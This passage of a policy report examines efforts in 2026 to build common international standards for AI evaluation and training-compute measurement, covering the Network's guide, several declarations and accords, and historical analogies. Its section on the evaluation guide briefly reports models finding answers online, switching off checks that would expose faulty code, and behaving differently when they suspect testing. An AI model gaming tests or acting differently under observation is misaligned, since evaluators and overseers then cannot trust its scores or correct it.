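However, the correction works only for that model. People rejected 19 of the 389 responses that the judge accepted from the second model, or 4.9 per cent. Applying the first model's correction would put the second model's score about 6 points too low. Unlike the toughness of the insulin laboratories' rabbits, the judge's leniency does not cancel out when evaluators compare two models, so people have to check a sample of the judge's grades for every model.

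### Eight principles and five open questions

On 13 February 2026 the Network published what had emerged from the San Diego meeting and its members' other work. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute, lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
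- choose settings that suit the aim, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical one;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

No institute had to give up a method to agree to these principles. An evaluator could follow all eight points and still get any of the three reading scores from the first exercise, as long as the report explained how. The principles do make it easier to find out why two results differ.

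The Network also listed five questions on which it had no agreed answer. By July, individual institutes had published their own views on three of them:

| Open question | Answer published by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? | None |
| What should evaluators with limited resources do first? | France: work out which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests |
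| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help people misuse models or let developers train on the test |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should evaluators test a whole system and not only the model inside it? | Singapore: build realistic environments and combine fixed rules, judge models and people |

### The guide of July 2026

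The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and automated grading.

An evaluator should first write down why they are running the evaluation and exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They should also record what the test leaves out and explain why the chosen tasks are a good measure of that ability.

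The next step is to choose a benchmark, and the guide recommends reading some of the questions before relying on its name. The benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard, since a test that all the best models pass can't be used to distinguish them. The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD were probably too easy when they used them in 2024, but they were studying the process rather than the model. The evaluator should also consider whether the model has seen the questions in training and whether reliable human scores are available for comparison.

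According to the guide, evaluators should always grade the outputs they are comparing in the same way, but how strictly they fix the prompts and settings depends on their aim. An evaluator comparing prompts has to keep everything else the same, while one trying to find out what each model is capable of may need a different prompt for each. By this rule, the three institutes in the first exercise were free to give Llama different instructions, but should not have compared the scores as if they measured the same thing.

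The guide gives its most precise advice on capability elicitation, warning against trying out prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true score is 50 per cent with each prompt. Each result has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will average about 59 per cent, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points. In practice the exaggeration would be smaller, because the prompts are tested on the same questions and their errors would be partly shared.

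To avoid this, the guide suggests splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator examines two to five questions closely, uses 70 to 80 per cent to improve the prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The final score is less precise because it is based on fewer questions. With 200 questions, the final set might contain only 45, which would raise the standard error of a score near 50 per cent from 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark the evaluator can keep more questions for the final set.

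Evaluators should also record the settings they used, including how long the model could reason, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's computers it ran on. The company matters because some providers run a compressed version of a model that performs worse. When a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades.

The section on debugging describes how a score can be wrong even when the software runs without errors. A model may find the answers online, or switch off the checks that would have exposed faults in its code. Reading the transcripts can reveal this. To find faults in their own set-up, evaluators should compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigate any large gap. This comparison might have caught the error in Singapore's first maths score. However, an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the results disagree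 with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The guide tells evaluators to report any such suspicion that a model puts into words and to discuss how it might have affected the results. It offers no way to correct the score, and warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Reading what models write may also become a less reliable check. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems seem to be weakening.

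### What the guide leaves out

The guide deals mainly with tests of capability. It does not cover:

- agents, beyond noting that much of its advice also applies to them;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- tests of professional work that need an expert to grade them;
- studies of how much a model helps people to do something, compared with an internet search;
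- open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test that uses long tasks in realistic settings;
- how to build a new evaluation;
- how to interpret the results.

The guide omits safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the second and third joint exercises. A regulator worried about hacking would want to know whether an agent can break into a network and whether its safeguards would stop it from trying. For both questions, the guide mostly refers readers to other publications. The members plan to write about agents next.

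Leaving out interpretation is easier to defend, because AI institutes could agree on a score and let each government decide whether it is alarming, as governments do with results from the OECD's chemical tests. But the OECD's guidelines fix the method of each test, while the Network's guide lets evaluators choose the ability, the benchmark and many of the settings. The guide also provides no reference model or set of tasks for checking their work.

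### The American draft behind the guide

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI had recently released it as a draft for public comment when the Network published its eight principles in February 2026. NIST wrote that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including this draft. CAISI had also hosted the meeting in San Diego.

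The Network took its three aims for designing a test from the American draft: comparable results, a resemblance to real use, and control of costs. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing the code. Its section on capability elicitation follows the draft in part, although the Americans call the process "performance optimisation". In July the Network was still citing the text as an initial public draft, so its guide depended on a document that the United States could change on its own.

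American power is one explanation for this influence, but other members also got their work into the guide. The method of splitting questions into three sets comes from the British institute. The guide recommends two software packages for running tests, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Singapore is a small country with little power over the other members, but it had a working tool and had helped lead all three exercises. This fits Mattli and Büthe's view that those who arrive early and well prepared shape the standard.

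### Slower formal standards and a faster private one

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company under it without measuring what the company's models can do. The committee also writes standards on testing, but the two organisations' voting procedure allows a new project up to three years to reach its final draft, so one that started on the day the Network was founded would have until November 2027.

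In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That October they agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts, partly by allowing publication without a second vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

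Those standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. For general-purpose models above its compute threshold, the EU has a code of practice instead. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the result follows from the test and holds outside it. As with the Network's principles, two evaluators could meet these requirements with different tests.

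MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, can move faster because it does not need countries to vote. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. By February 2025 the Network had used 400 AILuminate prompts in the second joint exercise. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

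AILuminate mostly grades a chatbot by comparing its rate of bad responses with that of a reference system built from existing models. This is closer to a reference preparation than anything the Network has published. But the comparison is fair only if the grading software is equally likely to miss bad responses from the chatbot and from the reference. In the Network's Japanese tests, bad responses made up a larger share of the responses the judge accepted from one model than from the other.

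## Which governments and companies have committed to common AI standards?

Governments and AI companies promised several times in 2026 to work on common standards for testing models. The most specific promise is in the Paris Declaration of 9 November, in which nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish test results in a standard format. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and it does not mention training compute.

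| Date in 2026 | Who signed | What they promised or asked for | Does it bind? | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | A World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance | It is a formal agreement between states to found a body | The United States and nearly all of Europe |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, common standards and possibly a new international institution | No | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India |
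| 29 September | President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to establish standards | No | Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | A common framework for evaluation, with results in a standard format | No | The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI |

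The founders of the Shanghai organisation include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced it would join before the signing.

The G20's innovation ministers also issued a statement on 2 September. G20 statements have no legal force, but the group is one of the few that include both the United States and China.

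### What the Paris Declaration promises

The governments of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone have committed to common AI standards. The companies that have done so include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text of the commitment.

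Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. "Common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" would support it. The framework would focus on the loss of human control and on misuse, including hacking and the use of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories do not write any of these standards or set a date for them, but they recognise that the Network could help make methods and results easier to compare.

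The promise about publication is more definite. The signatories agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

A standard format would help readers even if evaluators kept their own methods. For example, a form with a space for the instructions would have shown why the British and American reading scores in the Network's first joint exercise might differ. To show what either institute would have found with the other's instructions, the institutes would also have had to agree on the test.

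The word "non-sensitive" also leaves a large gap. Detailed results on hacking or biological weapons are among the most useful to regulators and the most likely to be sensitive. Each signatory decides what to withhold, so a company could publish only its reassuring results without breaking the agreement.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could reasonably claim to meet this commitment.

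Another, more strongly worded clause commits the signatories to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on the standards in each country. The United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models, so the clause requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic there.

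### The call for an international institution

By 21 September, 20 countries and the European Commission had backed the September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories. Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and other leaders could still join.

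The signatories ask different things of companies, governments and UN members. They want companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can require an unwilling company to test, but the signatories do not promise to pass such a law themselves. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region.

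The call is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The institution would also bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not specify who would choose the thresholds, what states would do once they met, or whether the institution's staff would carry out inspections.

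An AI institution that both set measurement standards and checked compliance would be unusual. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures maintains the metre standard but does not inspect its members, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization monitors a ban that diplomats wrote. The institution would have to settle how to measure a capability before it could reliably determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. If graders differed as much as they did in the Network's Japanese tests, they could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

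In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). This went further than the leaders, who had asked only to explore an institution that could make verification possible.

Five governments signed both the call and the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. At least eight of the Network's ten members signed one or both, counting the Commission's signature for the EU. The United States signed neither.

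### How the United States tests models

The US government has two arrangements for seeing models before release. CAISI, the part of NIST that represents the United States in the Network, runs the older one. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

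The second dates from 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order creates a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, and that some operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access. The order rules out mandatory licences.

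Accounts differ on what officials are supposed to do in those 30 days. Newsday (2026) describes a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems. An AI policy database's machine-written summary of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) mentions classified benchmarks. But Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the framework's only stated purpose for the access is to determine whether a model is covered.

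The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, while NIST only advises. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would be connected to CAISI's evaluations or separate from them. If it is separate, American officials could agree on methods with other countries through CAISI while other American officials judge the same models by methods nobody abroad has seen.

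That became more likely in August, when the administration chose not to publish its framework for the early-access programme. A group of advocates objected in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September. They supported the government's work on AI safety but wrote that the framework "must be public" and that officials should develop it openly.

The American framework cannot become a common standard while it stays secret, because other countries cannot adopt or check a procedure they have not seen. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, as MLCommons does with some of its prompts. A detailed test of weapons knowledge, for example, might help someone build a weapon. But these reasons apply less to the rules for choosing models, running tests and reporting results.

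### Who audits the companies?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies said they should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
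- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal duties, though it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might later turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

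The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that follows up on it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

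The order of these deadlines is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could write six different sets, and an auditor could truthfully report that each company meets its own.

Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent reviews of their work.

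Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so rules requiring accreditation would probably bring it customers. A second auditor, who has much the same interest, makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who do poor work. Still, the gap they both point to is real, and AI companies will pay their own auditors, as shipowners and carmakers did.

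Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon write the missing rules themselves. They plan a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, so they may have to choose their first auditors before anyone can certify those auditors.

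The AI companies' model for the proposed body is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies reportedly wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has yet described what powers the new body would have over a company that broke its rules. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that the head of the task force may still let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

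### Where the main governments stand

When the accord was launched, the vice president said the American administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

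Abroad, the United States has promoted using AI more than regulating it. In June it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of growth. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, the American speaker talked about adoption and economic growth. OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

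China presents itself as championing cooperation among all countries, and the Shanghai organisation is the main example. China has also begun to work on testing. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. China is outside the Network, so if both its effort and the Network's succeed, there could be two sets of testing methods. Scores from two different AI tests may have no simple conversion factor, unlike the rival units of electrical resistance.

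The European Union has gone furthest in legislating. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but it has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call. In Geneva, the EU supported an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed in Paris, but the EU as a body did not.

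Britain did not join the September call but signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. This gives Britain a chance to bring the United States and China into one agreement. Both could sign a list this broad without accepting a common test, and the independent checks would mean little until somebody specified how to do them.

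None of the four agreements in the table has both the United States and China as signatories. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, lists dialogue with China as a priority for the American task force. Both countries belong to the UN, which gave all 193 members a seat at the Geneva dialogue, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Its scientific panel, which has a three-year mandate, decided not to recommend policies because doing so might make its evidence look political.

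### Which absences matter most

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together about 10 per cent. Even if every government behind the September call and the Paris Declaration adopted one rule for counting compute, the rule would therefore cover at most about a tenth of this computing power on their own territory. They could also apply the rule to any developer that sells to their citizens, as the EU does, but they could not inspect data centres in the United States or China.

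American companies can fill part of the gap by signing for themselves:

| Company | White House accord | Paris Declaration | Testing agreement with CAISI, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |

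Google is the most important company absent from Paris. It develops some of the strongest models, and without its results nobody could use the shared repository to compare all the leading American developers. This gap should be fairly easy to close, since Google already lets CAISI test its models and is helping to plan the industry's own standards body.

No Chinese company signed either the accord or the declaration, and China's government has not signed a text that commits it to common tests with the West. The other countries would still benefit from a standard that only makes their results easier to compare. China's participation matters much more if governments attach limits to the results, because American companies would then have to accept limits that their Chinese rivals could ignore, and American officials already prefer voluntary promises.

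The lack of an American signature is a problem even for the more modest kind of standard. The United States has most of the leading developers, helped to write the Network's methods and sees many new models before the public does. If it keeps its early-access framework secret, other governments will know that American officials have examined a model, but not what they tested or how.

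## Which conditions of the earlier cases hold for AI?

Eight conditions strongly influenced how the earlier standards fared. The table shows whether each held for AI in December 2026, separately for training compute and for evaluation. "Partly" means a condition holds for some parties or some purposes.

| Condition | Earlier case | Compute | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity keeps its meaning over time | Insulin unit | Partly | No |
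| A common measure saves the parties money | Chemical safety tests | No | Partly |
| A large market or buyer rewards adoption | Bank capital | Partly | No |
| Specialists worked together before diplomats did | Nuclear test monitoring | No | Yes |
| The leading powers take part | Limit on nuclear test yields | No | Partly |
| People can check results without exposing secrets | Nuclear test yields | Partly | Partly |
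| The measured party cannot easily shape the result | Tanker equipment | Partly | No |
| There is a working procedure for revision | Metre and kilogram | No | Partly |

Compute mostly does better as a measurement, while evaluation has more cooperation behind it.

### Does the quantity keep its meaning?

A unit of insulin was nearly the same dose in the 1980s as in 1925, and 10²⁵ FLOP will likewise be the same amount of arithmetic in ten years. But governments use FLOP counts as a proxy for capability, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

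A government could lower its threshold on a schedule as training becomes more efficient, but it would need to know how fast efficiency improves. Suppose it cuts a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of three each year while efficiency improves sixfold. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer needs only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the capability that originally took 10²⁶, so the threshold is four times too high.

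The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that such comparisons mean much. They require a scale on which each unit is the same increase, as with degrees Celsius, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A threshold only requires a measure that puts models in the right order.

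Evaluations become uninformative sooner because models improve beyond what they can measure. According to an Anthropic article on the Chinese site 53AI, AI systems reproduced research results about 20 per cent of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. The evaluators at METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most they could measure without writing new tasks.

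Insulin references ran out too, and laboratories kept the unit the same by testing each new reference against the old one. Evaluators could link old and new benchmarks in the same way. But an insulin powder worked as a reference until it was used up, whereas a saturated benchmark stops distinguishing the best models while people are still using it.

### Who saves money, and who rewards adoption?

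The OECD's chemical tests spread because they let companies avoid repeating expensive studies. Counting compute costs little by comparison, because a developer already records its computing to plan and pay for it, and can apply two counting rules to the same records. A firm near a threshold might gain more from a common rule, because it could otherwise need separate legal advice in each country.

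Repeating evaluations costs more. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the Network's launch, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, which warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. The OECD's formula for pesticides gives a rough idea of the possible savings. Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, the tests for one government cost $2 million per model, and each further government would reject half of the results. If five governments require tests, a common standard saves:

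10 × $2 million × 50% × 4 = $40 million a year

If only one government requires tests, the standard saves nothing. Most governments still rely on voluntary testing, so the savings are largely hypothetical.

Banks adopted the Basel ratio partly because foreign lenders and supervisors wanted to see it. Few AI customers have such influence. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said adoption of international standards was low, with exceptions including the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. In some industries a few large buyers can demand certificates from all their suppliers, but AI developers sell to every sector, so no single group of customers can easily do this.

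Access to the EU's market gives developers a reason to use the EU's method of counting compute, although a firm whose total is over the threshold gets extra duties rather than a reward. Governments could include common evaluation tests in their own contracts. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the Network's guide available to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, but did not require them to follow it.

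Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed using trade to create the missing reward. An international scheme would certify countries whose AI rules met a minimum standard, and import and export rules would favour them. This resembles the pressure on banks outside the Basel Committee. The scheme would probably need at least one very large market to take part.

### Specialists and the leading powers

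The Group of Scientific Experts worked on monitoring nuclear tests for more than seventeen years before negotiators needed its results. The Network has begun similar work on evaluation. The main doubt is whether the Network is still a working laboratory partnership, since Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

No such group exists for compute. The Frontier Model Forum and the EU's outside experts each wrote advice on how to count compute, and Kaplan has offered to collaborate with other developers on shared measures for pacing AI. Perhaps a formal group is unnecessary, because the existing pieces of advice are fairly similar and FLOP are easier to define than capabilities. But nobody has had to reconcile the remaining differences, such as how to treat synthetic data.

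The 1974 limit on nuclear test yields bound the two countries with the largest weapons programmes. The United States and China have no common rule for measuring AI compute or for evaluating AI. Evaluation is rated "partly" because the United States belongs to the Network, though NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

Countries could still start without those that have most of the computing power, as the founders of the Metre Convention did without Britain. This approach suits a common reporting format, which is useful to whoever adopts it, better than a limit, which would not cover the countries with most of the computing power.

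### Secrets and manipulation

The cable method of 1988 measured an explosion without revealing how the bomb worked. An auditor can similarly measure compute by multiplying chips by hours, without looking at the model. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log their work in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if governments wanted to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to deceive the auditor.

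A measurement with a 6 per cent error can show roughly how much a company computes, but it could miss a single training run. The company with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the error applies to that total, it is 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find out what a particular run did, the auditor would have to look at code and data that the company wants to keep secret.

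An outside evaluator can test many of a model's capabilities without seeing its parameters. Questions about the developer's own work are more sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

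METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise, and similar terms might work for evaluators from several countries. But METR found that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second opinion would have been especially useful.

Tanker owners could not easily fake separate ballast tanks. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but a company can partly decide which work counts as training, and it can honestly get below a threshold by finding a better algorithm. A reader could fairly change the verdict for compute to "no" for these reasons. However, a developer cannot lower an honest count without doing less of the arithmetic that the rule covers.

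Developers can more easily influence evaluations, whether to raise or lower a score. Independent evaluators with secret tasks can prevent some of this, as Europe's road tests did for cars. They are less protected against models that recognise when they are being tested, because new tasks may still look like a test.

### Changing a standard without losing it

The bureau responsible for the metre has an established way to change its definition. For AI, the European Commission can amend its own compute threshold, but no international body can revise a rule that several governments share. The lack of such a body may be less of a handicap than it seems, because each government can act without waiting for anyone with a veto to agree. However, their rules may then diverge further.

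The Network can write new guides, but it has no agreed way to retire a method or convert old scores into new ones, so this condition is at best partly met. ISO has a more formal procedure, but Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that ISO standards typically come up for revision every five years. A committee can start sooner, but if training efficiency triples every year, it improves 243-fold over a five-year cycle.

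### Years of negotiation and months of progress

The dates below run from an early proposal, or the start of joint work, to agreement.

| Standard | Start | Agreement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 1867 | 1875 | Governments approved the prototypes in 1889 |
| Ohm | 1861 | 1881 | A conference settled a legally usable unit in 1908 |
| Insulin unit | 1923 | 1925 | Thirty-one countries had adopted the League's drug units by 1937 |
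| Limit on nuclear test yields | 1974 | 1974 | The treaty entered into force in 1990 |
| Bank capital | January 1987 | July 1988 | More than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s |
| Adjusted Peak Performance | April 2005 | December 2005 | The United States adopted it in April 2006 |
| The Network's evaluation guide | November 2024 | July 2026 | Australia published it the same month |

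The quickest agreements started from a text or a number proposed by one or two powerful members. Adoption often took longer than negotiation, so a fast agreement does not guarantee fast adoption.

AI would change considerably even during a fast negotiation. The next table shows how much less compute a developer would need for the same capability by the end of the negotiation if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year.

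| Length of negotiation | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as for Adjusted Peak Performance | 2 times less | 3 times less |
| 18 months, as for bank capital | 5 times less | 15 times less |
| 36 months, the longest ISO schedule | 27 times less | 216 times less |

Some parts of an AI standard, such as the definition of a FLOP and the layout of a test report, could last for years. Compute thresholds and test questions need replacing much sooner, so it would make sense to agree on them provisionally and keep them separate from the parts that last.

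Provisional standards have worked before, as France's provisional metre did until 1799. A provisional rule for compute could require developers to report two totals, one with synthetic data and discarded runs and one without. Governments could then see how much the disputed items changed the total before choosing which total to use.

Some models need to take both a provisional evaluation and its replacement so that evaluators can convert thresholds from one to the other. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on the old test and 20, 35 and 50 on the new one. If safeguards were required at 80 on the old test, evaluators could start with a threshold of 35 on the new one. They have to make this comparison before models reach the top of the old test, because scores of 98, 99 and 99 would give little guidance on where to set the new threshold. The conversion could also fail for models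 with a different mix of abilities.

Governments may fail to update a provisional limit, as happened with the American export threshold of 6 MTOPS. An expiry date would force them to review the limit, but a country that disliked it could then end it by refusing to renew it. If the old limit stays in force by default, a country that likes an outdated limit can keep it by blocking any change. Provisional measurement methods therefore look much easier to manage than provisional limits.

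### A treaty that limits training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty with compute limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Their agreement would sort new training runs by size:

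| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection.

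The draft has a precise rule for counting operations. A developer counts the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence depends on bit length, as in the American chip ratings, a run of 8 × 10²³ operations with 32-bit numbers counts as 1.6 × 10²⁴ and is illegal. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doesn't lower the count, because each operation still counts in full.

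The definition of a training run includes large searches for good settings if they update a model's parameters, which closes one gap in the industry's advice. It does not clearly include generating synthetic data, which took 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example, as much as the treaty would allow for a whole training run. Inspectors might still stop this, because runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

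MIRI explains the numbers in a separate post. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so its researchers chose a limit a little below the compute used for some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later and wanted to allow for algorithms improving by then.

The lower threshold is set high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Running constantly at peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 18 days and five years.

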